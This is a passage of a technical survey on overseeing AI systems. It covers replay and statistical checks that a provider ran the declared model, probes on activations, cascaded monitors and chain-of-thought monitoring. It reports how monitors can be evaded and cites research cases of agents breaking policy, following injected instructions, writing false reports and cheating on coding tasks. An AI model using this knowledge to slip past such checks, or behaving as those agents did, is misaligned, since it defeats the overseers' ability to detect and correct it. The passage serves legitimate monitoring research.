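| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, tested by Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | 1.67–10.3 times the time per token |
| Detent | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | 1.04–1.17 times the time per token |

The largest slowdowns in the table come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. When Xin and colleagues reduced the load to what each system could handle, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases they report. They also moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and compared it with Detent on Llama-3.1-8B. With every request repeatable, LLM-42's median response time was about four to five times Detent's. When at most a fifth of requests had to be repeatable, LLM-42 was up to 2.6% faster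 than Detent at processing long documents in bulk. Detent's developers ran these tests of a competing system themselves, but their copy of LLM-42 performed within about 1% of the official version in the matching online test.

Detent's most useful result for replay concerns replies sampled at random with a known seed, the number that determines all the random draws. On each of three models, 512 such replies were identical to the last bit when generated in other batches, and the token probabilities matched exactly when the researchers recomputed them from the finished text. Throughput was 84% to 92% of the ordinary level. But the outputs match only within one deployment, so an auditor needs the same model, software and fixed values, and the same type and number of GPUs.

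### Repeatability that fails on some models

A server mode labeled deterministic can still fail to repeat its results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, generated replies, then ran the same text through the network again as one long prompt and compared the model's raw scores for every possible next token across the two runs. An auditor who replays by prefill makes the same comparison. The table shows how many of 384 positions matched to the last bit. FA3 and Triton are two families of attention kernels.

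| Serving software | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, ordinary | 59 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

Some of the mismatches on Gemma occur because, in both programs, the FA3 kernels use the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether to mask distant tokens, and this also changes how they divide the sums. The resulting differences in the last digit usually leave the chosen token unchanged, and Qin and colleagues stress that these mismatches need not be bugs. But when a deterministic mode passes on one model, an auditor still has little evidence that it will pass on another.

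Qin and colleagues' serving program, Vosti, comes with a proof that a request's scores don't depend on scheduling, batching or reused cache entries. The proof for the main program is about 65,000 lines long, for 14,000 lines of code, and a computer checks it in under a minute. A separate tool analyses the kernels. Both the proof and the kernel analysis still rely on the compiler and the GPU working as expected. On an H200 GPU, Vosti decoded 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the ordinary modes of both vLLM and SGLang.

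### Comparing tokens with a tolerance

Providers use different GPUs and change their software often, so an auditor can't always require an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues developed a test for this situation, Token-DiFR, that works without changes to the provider's kernels. It relies on how most serving software samples tokens. For each candidate token, the software adds a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to the model's score and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers.

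1. The provider declares the model, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed, then generates a reply.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the reply through a trusted copy of the model in one prefill pass, which gives the scores at every position.
3. The verifier adds the same random numbers and finds the token it would have chosen at each position.
4. If the provider's token is different, the verifier records the gap between the two totals, up to a maximum. If the tokens agree, the gap is zero.
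5. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on honest runs.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the verifier's scores for "quick" and "fast" are 5.00 and 4.60. Adding the random numbers 0.10 and 0.52 gives totals of 5.10 and 5.12, so the verifier's choice is "fast". The provider's hardware gave "quick" a score of 5.03, for a total of 5.13, so the reply contains "quick". The gap between the verifier's totals for the two words is 0.02, which rounding can easily cause. If the reply had contained a word with a verifier total of 2.12, the gap would have been 3.00.

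The verifier feeds in the provider's tokens instead of generating its own, so one mismatch doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. The test therefore works even though two freely generated replies soon diverge.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts. They report that over 98% of tokens match in honest runs, though their detailed figures are a little lower in two cases, with 97% when Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on an A100 and the verifier used an H200, and 95% when the provider used different serving software. The share of matching tokens is a weak test on its own. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched, because many words are nearly certain from the context.

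The sizes of the gaps are much more informative. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. AUROC is the chance that a random dishonest batch of tokens scores higher on the test than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the second row, the provider rounded the weights to 4 bits each to save memory, and in the third, it stored the key-value cache in 8 bits.

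| Deviation | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.9776 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 8-bit key-value cache | 0.8317 | 0.9218 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5284 | 0.5561 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

An AUROC of 0.9993 slightly overstates how well the test works for an auditor who must make few false accusations. When Karvonen and colleagues considered only thresholds that accuse at most 1% of honest batches, the score for 4-bit weights fell to 0.977 after 300 tokens, though it reached 1 after 1,000 tokens.

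The test performs worst when the honest runs come from different hardware. An honest run of Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100 had an average gap of 0.02, as large as the gap from an 8-bit cache on the verifier's own type of GPU. With the other serving software, the average gap for an honest run was 0.06, larger than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues left that software out of their main baseline because it behaved too differently. Someone therefore has to decide which differences count as honest, since that cannot be settled statistically. When provider and verifier used the same GPUs and software, the test reliably detected every deviation within a few thousand tokens, including the small change in temperature.

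Some weak results depend on how the verifier combines the gaps. In one simulated bug, the sampler chose at random between the model's two most likely tokens 1% of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed hardware, the average gap didn't reveal the bug, but a score that counted only the very largest gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

A verifier without the seed can still check whether the reply's tokens have about the right average probability. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider can defeat this test by rounding the model's weights to 4 bits, then lowering the temperature until the average looks normal. The test then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. They didn't test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Checking it would also require the provider to record which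 tokens the large model had accepted.

### Activation fingerprints

The same researchers also developed Activation-DiFR, which finds deviations with far fewer tokens than Token-DiFR. Token-DiFR gets no information from a position where both sides choose the same token, although the activations behind it may differ. In Activation-DiFR, the provider multiplies an activation vector by a random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a handful, and sends these with the reply. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two results. Random matrices roughly preserve distances, so a large difference in the activations remains visible. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test detected 4-bit weights with an AUROC of 0.9997 from two tokens, and an 8-bit cache with an AUROC of 1.0000 from 16 tokens.

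TOPLOC, an earlier method from 2025, uses the 128 largest activations in the final layer. The provider compresses and sends their positions and values, and the verifier recomputes them. TOPLOC applies a single threshold to all models, which Karvonen and colleagues found too coarse to detect changes such as rounded weights. For a fairer comparison, they trained a detector on TOPLOC's measurements too. The table shows how much data is needed to detect an 8-bit cache with a score of at least 0.999. The score counts only thresholds with under 1% false alarms.

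| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, same GPUs | 0.312 bytes per token | 0.625 bytes per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same GPUs | 0.281 bytes per token | 0.562 bytes per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100, verifier on H200 | 7.25 bytes per token | 32 bytes per token |

Even 32 bytes is far less than the 1.3 MB per token that a minimal trace of LLaMA 3-70B takes up. So little data is enough because the verifier recomputes the activations and only needs to detect a difference.

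Fingerprints don't show that the model wrote the text. A provider could write anything, run the correct model over it and send perfect fingerprints. The provider would still have to run the full model, which would save no money, so fingerprints work well against a provider who wants to cut costs. The verifier also needs the seed and must compare tokens to catch a provider who wants to alter what the user reads.

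### How many runs to replay

An auditor rarely needs to replay every run. Suppose a provider completes 10,000 runs, 100 of them deviate from the declared computation, and the auditor replays each run with a probability of 1%. Each deviating run has a 99% chance of not being replayed, so the chance of missing all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The auditor has about a 63% chance of catching at least one. If the auditor replays each run with a probability of 5%, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

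In general, if m runs deviate and the auditor replays a share p, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

When only one run deviates, the chance of catching it is p, so an auditor who replays 1% of runs has a 1% chance of catching a single disastrous one. Sampling at that rate can therefore detect a cheaper model that a provider uses every day, but it is unlikely to catch a single act of sabotage. The provider must also commit to its outputs before it learns which runs the auditor will replay.

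These figures assume that each check is perfect. If a check detects a deviating run only half the time, replaying 1% of runs has a 39% chance of catching at least one, instead of 63%. Checks are likely to miss subtle deviations in short replies, since Token-DiFR may need thousands of tokens to detect an 8-bit cache. The auditor can combine many replies, but then learns only that something is wrong with the batch.

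False alarms can also be as common as real detections. If the test wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, an auditor who replays 100 runs from the example can expect about one false alarm and one real deviation. The auditor could repeat the replay on the provider's exact hardware before accusing anyone. On a server whose runs repeat exactly, any mismatch would be evidence of a deviation without this second replay.

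The replays take little computation. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of decode, so replaying a reply takes a fifth to a third as much computing time as generating it. Replaying 1% of replies adds about 0.2% to 0.3% to the total computing time, and replaying 5% adds about 1% to 1.7%. The saving is smaller for runs with long prompts and short replies, because the original server also processed the prompt in parallel. To replay an agent's run, the auditor also needs the recorded tool results.

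Making a run exactly repeatable can therefore add much more time than checking it. Detent added 4% to 17% to the time per token on every run, including runs that nobody replayed. Token-DiFR requires the provider only to share the seed, but the auditor must then make a statistical judgement. A provider with ordinary customers would probably choose a tolerant test like Token-DiFR. Exact repeatability may be worth the delay for a small number of high-stakes runs, where one false alarm or missed deviation matters.

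### Cryptographic proofs

All these tests require a trusted copy of the model, which customers don't have when a company keeps its weights secret. *Zero-knowledge proofs* remove this requirement. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, then proves, without revealing the weights, that a model with those weights produced the result. Like interactive proofs, these proofs rely on random questions, but they usually need no back-and-forth between the two sides.

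Published proving times can mislead because they cover different amounts of work. Karvonen and colleagues cite two early systems. For one forward pass of LLaMA-2-13B on A100 GPUs, zkLLM (2024) took 986 seconds for commitments and 803 seconds for the proof. ZKTorch (2025) took about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B. Following the TOPLOC paper, Karvonen and colleagues multiply zkLLM's times by 2,000 to estimate the time for 2,000 tokens, and get about 23 days for the commitments and 18 for the proofs.

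The 18-day estimate is correct only if a forward pass covers one token and the provider has to repeat the commitments for each token. But one pass can cover an entire finished reply, and one commitment to the weights can serve every later proof. If zkLLM's 803 seconds are for a pass over 2,000 tokens, proving the whole reply takes 13 minutes. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the shorter time more plausible. It describes a system that uses similar mathematics and needed 131 seconds for 512 tokens on a model of the same size. If zkLLM's time were for one token, zkLLMPoT would be about 3,000 times as fast per token.

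| System (2026) | Computation | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK | One transformer block of width 128, on a Xeon processor | 94 s | about 1.8 s |
| zkLLMPoT | Main operations for 512 tokens, models of 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 s | under 0.5 s |
| zkLLMPoT | Main operations for 512 tokens, 13 billion parameters | 131 s | under 0.5 s |
| FlashProve-Next | 153 samples from a run of Qwen3-0.6B, on an RTX 6000D GPU | 450 s | about 0.01 s |

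None of these times is for a complete proof of a large model's reply. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with cryptographic fingerprints, so many machines can work in parallel. A block of width 256 needed more than the test computer's 64 GB of memory. For the 12 blocks of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with a width of 768, Wang projects a time of about 14 minutes on one GPU but hasn't measured it. LLaMA 3-70B has almost seven times as many layers and is more than ten times as wide. Wang recommends the method for medical or legal decisions and for later audits, where a delay of some minutes is acceptable, but not for conversation.

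The times for zkLLMPoT come from tests of the main operations, not from a proof of the whole model. Liang and colleagues designed zkLLMPoT for a different kind of audit. The developer commits to a model's weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then proves how well that model did on them. This prevents the developer from training the model on the test or substituting a better one.

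Most of these systems convert the model's numbers to integers, because cryptographic proofs can't easily represent floating-point rounding. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that the provider then proves something about a model it doesn't run. When two tokens are nearly tied, the integer version may choose a different one from the model the provider runs, and an honest provider then has no valid proof. Song considers FlashProve the most efficient of the integer systems and puts its proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times the prefill time on a server with eight H100s. On that basis, proving 1% of runs would very roughly add 15% to 30% to the provider's computation, about a hundred times as much as replaying the same runs.

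Song's own system leaves the server's arithmetic unchanged and proves only a random sample of its steps, each within a tolerance for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. But Song argues that realistic ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect nearly every step. Lowering this limit from 50% to 10% takes about 6.6 times as many samples and proportionally more proving time. FlashProve-Next is the work of a single independent researcher, and Song says the proof is unfinished that the fast version, which produced the 450-second result, keeps the weights secret.

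### What a match leaves open

A successful replay or proof confirms that the output follows from the declared model and settings, but not that it is correct or that the model is safe. If training has taught a model to insert a flaw into certain programs, an honest server will reproduce the flaw every time, and the replay will match exactly. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of a serving program that is perfectly deterministic because it always returns the same meaningless token.

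The overseer also doesn't learn what else the provider's machines did. Song points out that a proof shows the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which machine produced it. A provider could write a reply with a smaller model and then run the larger one over it. The sampling check would catch this only if the larger model would have chosen different tokens. The provider could also run an undeclared second job on the same hardware, and no check of the first run would reveal it.

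Replay limits what someone can hide in the choice of words. An intruder who controls a server could leak secrets by choosing between equally natural tokens, but when the seed is known, usually only one token is valid at each position. Karvonen and colleagues found only two or three plausible alternatives when provider and verifier disagreed. However, replay would not catch a message that the model itself puts into its reply, because the trusted copy would write the same message.

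A faithful replay of a run that looks suspicious also recovers activations that nobody stored. Overseers can then interpret them with the J-lens or a natural language autoencoder, with the same errors as on the original run.

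## Experiments on reading a model's activations as it runs

To answer one fixed question, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack, an overseer can use a probe, a small classifier that checks the model's activations as the model runs. This adds almost no computation and doesn't require a description of every activation.

### Linear probes

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the simplest kind, the linear probe, in 2016. It takes the activation vectors x₁ to xₙ that one layer computes for the n tokens of a prompt and calculates

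score = b + (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n.

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation vector x, and b is a constant. The product w·x is calculated by multiplying each weight by its matching number and adding up the results. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability, and the probe raises an alarm if that probability exceeds a threshold.

Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers, w is (2, −1) and b is −1. A prompt has three tokens with the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1). Their dot products with w are 2, −1 and 5, which average 2. Adding b gives a score of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%.

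To train a probe, a developer collects prompts with and without the property, labels them, runs them through the model and saves the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The model's weights stay the same. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used activations from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and went through the training data 1,000 times.

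A probe adds little computation because the forward pass has already computed its inputs. For LLaMA 3-70B, a linear probe adds about 0.00001% to the forward pass's computation, as much as a J-lens score for one word, because both multiply each activation vector by one fixed vector. Averaging these products over a text requires only a running total, so the overhead per token doesn't grow with the text's length. Unlike the J-lens, which takes its vector from the model's vocabulary, a probe gets its vector from labelled examples, so researchers can use it to look for properties that no single word names.

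### Attacks hidden in long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are a serious problem because attacks are rare and resemble legitimate security work. Suppose 100 of every million prompts are attacks. A probe that flags 0.7% of harmless prompts and misses 8.6% of attacks would then flag about 7,000 harmless prompts and 91 attacks. The researchers therefore weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they combined all the errors into one figure.

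They trained most probes only on short prompts and tested them on kinds they had not seen in training, including prompts of up to a million tokens that hid an attack request before, after or between large amounts of code. The linear probe missed 99% of these long prompts because it averages across all tokens. If 97 more tokens follow in the three-token example, each with a product of −1, the average falls from 2 to −0.91 and the probability from 73% to 13%, although the suspicious token is still there.

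Researchers at Anthropic had proposed a remedy in 2025, a probe that uses the highest value reached by a moving average. The average starts at zero and moves halfway towards each new token's product. In the example it goes from 1 to 0 to 2.5, and later harmless tokens can't lower that maximum. When Kramár and colleagues tried this formula on their own data, it missed only 1.7% of the long attacks. But a longer text offers more chances for a high value, and the probe flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. These figures come from Google DeepMind's training data and thresholds, so they don't measure Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's 2026 version also reads activations from every layer instead of one.

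The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests first passes each activation through a small neural network. It then averages the results over windows of ten tokens, using a learned weight for each token, and uses the highest-scoring window. The table compares this probe with the other two and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts as text. For the disguised attacks, another model had rewritten each request as part of a story.

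| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Moving average | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

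The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The errors are close partly because of the weighting. The probe missed about twice as many attacks as Flash when the attacks were disguised or spread over several turns.

Training on long prompts also reduced one probe's weighted error to 2.38%, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations of million-token prompts no longer fitted in the chips' memory.

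### Cascades

A cascade sends only the doubtful cases to a more expensive model. Let the probe cost p per prompt, let the expensive monitor cost m, and let the probe refer a share r of the prompts. Every prompt incurs p, and a share r also incurs m, so

average cost = p + r·m.

Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. The cascade accepts prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one and sends the rest to Gemini. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini, so the average cost per prompt depends almost entirely on the share of prompts sent to Gemini. When 8% of prompts go to Gemini Flash, the average cost is about 8% of the cost of sending it every prompt, assuming that all prompts cost the same to check.

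At that rate the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars for most settings overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Past a certain point, referring more prompts to Flash increased the error, presumably because the probe was more reliable than Flash on the prompts that the probe scored as clear cases.

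A cascade misses any attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless, because the second model (here Gemini) never receives it. An attacker who can reliably evade the probe therefore doesn't have to evade the second model. If the probe scores 5% of attacks as clearly harmless, the cascade misses at least 5%, however good the second model is.

### Probes that can stop early

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, put the cascade inside the probe itself. Their probe takes the average activation z and computes

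score = b + w·z + Q₂(z) + Q₃(z) + Q₄(z) + Q₅(z).

The first two terms together form a linear probe. Each Qₖ is a weighted sum of 64 powers (u·z)ᵏ, each with its own learned vector u. Q₂ can therefore respond to pairs of numbers in the activation, Q₃ to groups of three, and so on. The researchers trained the linear part first, froze it, and then trained the remaining terms one at a time. In use, the probe adds terms only until the probability is clearly high or low.

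The researchers tested probes on four open models with WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many written to deceive safety systems. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

| Model | Linear probe | All five terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 88.1 |
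| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.5 |

The extra terms raised scores by at most 1.4 points. Changing the test data had a much larger effect. The same probes scored between 95 and 98 on held-out prompts from the training set, 10 to 13 points higher than on ToxicChat, a different collection. On ToxicChat, the five-term probe for Gemma caught 82% of the toxic prompts, but more than half of the prompts it flagged were labeled harmless. Oldfield and colleagues attribute this mainly to different definitions of harm. A developer who uses a probe on a new service may therefore have to check its labels as well as its accuracy.

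Stopping early also saves very little computation overall. Evaluating all five terms takes about 257 times as many multiplications as a linear probe, but doing so from scratch at every token would add only 0.003% to the computation of a model as wide as LLaMA 3-70B. Early stopping saves much more when the next stage is another language model.

### Forecasting an agent's next action

The probes described so far classify what a user asks for. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tried to predict what an agent was about to do. They built pairs of simulated tasks that differ only in one fact, such as a line of company policy, that determines whether the agent may take a certain action. Their linear probe reads activations from five layers at the end of the agent's reasoning, just before the agent writes the tool call. The training data included examples of the same action taken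 with permission, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising actions that look risky.

The table gives AUROC over four open models. The researchers trained the text classifier, a simple program, on word frequencies. The text monitor is a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, that reads the history and the agent's reasoning.

| Moment | Probe | Text classifier | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent reads the deciding fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
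| At the decision, against all other actions | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| At the decision, against the same action with permission | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

The probe's early lead is real but too small to be of much use. Two actions before the violation, the text classifier already did better, scoring 0.714 against the probe's 0.660. At the decision, the probe and both methods that read text forecast violations well. By then the agent has usually written out its plan, so the text contains most of what a monitor needs. On the subset of decisions where the researchers scored the text monitor, it beat the probe by 0.022.

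Before the deciding fact appears, the two versions of the task are identical, so by Ferrando's proposition no monitor can do better than chance. Reading the activations doesn't help, because they depend only on the weights and the text so far.

Forecasting a violation before the agent acts leaves time to prevent it. When the probe raised an alarm, Fayyazi and colleagues regenerated the agent's turn while adding a vector to its activations to steer it away from violations. For Gemma 4, one intervention cut violations in that turn from 41% to 5.5%, but in 70% of the prevented cases the agent committed the violation within the next six turns. Checking every action worked much better for Gemma 4. The system steered the agent at the first alarm and asked an approver about any later ones. Violations over the whole task fell from 70% to 9%, and the agent still completed all the permitted work. For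 gpt-oss-20b, violations fell only from 78% to 60%. The approver was a simulation that applied each task's rules, so these figures don't account for mistakes a human approver might make.

### What a probe and a text monitor cost

Fayyazi and colleagues also counted the operations each method adds per action. Two of their agents are dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small fraction of their weights for each token and so need much less computation. The figures for the text monitor assume its best case, in which it reuses earlier work and processes only new text.

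| Agent | Type | Probe, as a share of the agent's turn | Text monitor, relative to the agent's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | dense | 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 times |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | dense | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 times |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | mixture of experts | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 41 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | mixture of experts | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 64 times |

The probe therefore adds about one hundred-millionth to the agent's computation. The ratios for the text monitor depend heavily on the choice of monitor. All four rows use the same dense model as the monitor, so its computation looks large next to that of the two agents that use little. The monitor also wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning per check, which account for roughly 70% to 85% of its computation, assuming two operations per parameter per token. A smaller monitor, or one that answered without reasoning first, would use much less computation but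 might be less accurate.

The difference in delay is just as large. On one H100 GPU, a call to the text monitor took 33 seconds, while an agent's turn took 6 to 30 seconds. The probe's arithmetic took less than 20 microseconds on an ordinary processor, but the system Fayyazi and colleagues timed took 32 to 97 milliseconds per action because it ran an extra forward pass to get the activations. A developer can avoid that pass only by using serving software that exposes the activations before discarding them.

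When the text monitor needs this much computation, even a cascade can use more than the agent does. On a different benchmark, a recalibrated version of the probe flagged 2.8% of Gemma's actions. If the text monitor examined each flagged action using 41 times the computation of an agent's turn, it would add 0.028 × 41, or about 115%, to the agent's computation. To keep the addition below 10%, the probe would have to flag no more than about one action in 400.

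### Original activations and later readings

A model's activations might contain evidence of how it reached its answer that can't be recovered by having it reread the text. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this with anecdotes from an online forum. After a hint from the user about the answer, a model judged whether the writer of each anecdote was in the wrong. A monitor then predicted whether the model would have answered differently without the hint, which the researchers knew from a separate run.

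Each monitor was a small set of additional weights inside the model. The researchers switched these on only after the model had answered, so the monitor could read the whole key-value cache without having influenced it. They trained one monitor on the cache from the original text and three others on caches from altered versions of the text. All four had to predict what happened in the original run.

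| What the model read | AUROC, four models | Advantage of the original |
|---|---|---|
| The original conversation | 0.96–0.98 | – |
| The same words, packed into one user message | 0.95–0.97 | 0.004–0.014 |
| The same conversation, after a note that it was a replay | 0.95–0.97 | 0.005–0.022 |
| A paraphrase | 0.87–0.91 | 0.067–0.102 |

The original's advantage over the best altered version for each model was at most 0.014, and for one of the four models it was too small to distinguish from chance. On a second task, in which the model was given a hidden instruction to accept a software change, the advantage was about 0.01 for each of the two models tested.

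The monitors could read information that was present only in the activations. In a preliminary test, the researchers either added a random vector to the activations or subtracted it, and a monitor learned to detect which they had done, although nothing in the text revealed it. The small advantage therefore suggests that most of the useful evidence in this task was not specific to the original run. A model that processes the same anecdote again largely produces the same assessment of it, and that assessment is a good guide to what the model would have answered without the hint.

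The original activations helped more in the 13% to 17% of cases where a paraphrase changed whether the hint made a difference. The model was probably close to undecided in many of these, so small details of the original run mattered more. All the monitors did worse on these cases, but the one with the original cache had the highest average score for every model.

### Recording now or replaying later

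Even the "original" cache in this study came from a replay. The researchers saved the exact tokens and ran them through the model again, one request at a time, with the same software and precision. For Qwen3-14B, they also trained monitors on caches from the live run, and those monitors performed almost identically. This supports the case for recomputing activations for an audit instead of storing them. Rounding differences between servers should matter less than an added note or a new message format, but Oldfield and colleagues kept the set-up fixed and didn't measure the effect of rounding.

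An auditor who relies on replay needs to keep the exact wording, because paraphrasing reduced performance by up to 0.10. A log that replaces old messages with a summary, as Codex does with long conversations, may not be good enough. The auditor may also need to train a separate monitor for each format, since every monitor in the study was trained and tested on the same kind of text. The models gave one-word answers without written reasoning, so the result may not hold for an agent that works for hours.

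To block an action, an overseer can replay a single turn after the agent writes a tool call and before the tool runs. Fayyazi and colleagues' system does this with an extra forward pass, which takes less than a tenth of a second and doesn't require storing activations.

### Detecting one property

A probe reduces thousands of numbers to one score. Many different computations can produce the same score, and the score doesn't show how one state led to the next. A probe is much further from recovering a whole algorithm than an attribution graph is.

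A probe can also detect something narrower than its name suggests. Fayyazi and colleagues' probe seems to detect whether the agent believes an action is forbidden. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's output. At a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless actions, the probe flagged only 7% to 12% of the actions that followed the attacker's instructions. The agents had mistaken these instructions for the user's, so they had no such belief to detect. After the researchers refitted the probe on 29 of the benchmark's tasks, it flagged 88% to 89% of the actions that followed the attacker's instructions. In another test, gpt-oss-20b broke a company's rules because it hadn't checked them, and the original probe didn't reduce these violations.

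A probe may work well without having found the variable that the model uses. Fayyazi and colleagues trained another probe to forecast whether an agent's final report would be false. Fitting it on two different parts of the data gave almost perpendicular directions, although both helped to forecast false reports. Pushing the activations along such a direction didn't make the reports more honest. A direction that only correlates with a lie falls well short of Christiano's standard, which requires the overseer to know what the model knows.

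Knowing exactly how the probe reached its score doesn't help much either. *Beyond Linear Probes* calculates how much each pair of numbers in the activation contributed. When a prompt asked for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the probe's first two terms gave a score of 18.11, and the strongest pairs contributed about 0.005 each. The score is spread over so many pairs that a person can't make sense of the calculation.

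A thousand linear probes would add only about 0.01% to the computation of running LLaMA 3-70B, so computation doesn't limit how many properties an overseer can monitor. But someone has to think of each property and collect labelled examples of it, and the false alarms add up. If each probe independently flagged 1% of harmless prompts, more than 99.99% of harmless prompts would set off at least one probe.

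## How much of the reasoning appears in the written text

A probe can find only properties that its developers thought of, whereas a reader of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer or action, can notice something that nobody was looking for. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a second model monitor OpenAI's o3-mini for cheating on coding tasks. They found that reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs, even when the reader was GPT-4o, a weaker model. This monitoring works only if the reasoning passes through the text and the text records it accurately. The network's design partly determines whether the reasoning passes through the text, but has very little effect on whether the record is accurate.

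### Why long reasoning needs written tokens

In a transformer such as LLaMA 3-70B, information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens. Attention in layer 40 can use only what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. A result that first appears in layer 60 can therefore influence layers 61 to 80 at later tokens. It can reach lower layers, such as layer 5, only through a token the model writes, which enters the first layer on the next forward pass.

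A chain of dependent operations that avoids the written tokens passes through at most 80 layers, however long the text grows. A model asked to square a large number, divide by another, keep the remainder, and repeat this 10,000 times would have to write down intermediate results, because nobody knows a general way to do it without thousands of sequential steps. Each written token is a choice among 128,256 options and holds about 17 bits, while an internal vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each holds 131,072 bits.

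In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) saw an opportunity for oversight in written reasoning, though they warned that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed. The argument that a model must write its reasoning down applies only to tasks that are hard because their steps depend on one another. A transformer can do a lot of work in parallel in a single pass, and can answer a question about a spider's legs without writing anything down.

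### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the argument into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between two points that a person can read. Counting layers would be simpler, but people disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the network down into a circuit of simple gates. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one number. The depth of a network f is then

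depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute f, of the longest path through the circuit.

The definition excludes enormous circuits, because a table listing the output for every possible input would make any function look shallow. For a language model, the definition treats all the forward passes behind a reply as one large circuit, and each path through it ends when it reaches a readable point.

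Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so the published algorithm computes an upper bound from the network as its developers built it:

1. Mark the readable points, such as the tokens of the prompt and the reply.
2. Start at one of them and follow the operations that produced it, stopping wherever a path meets another readable point.
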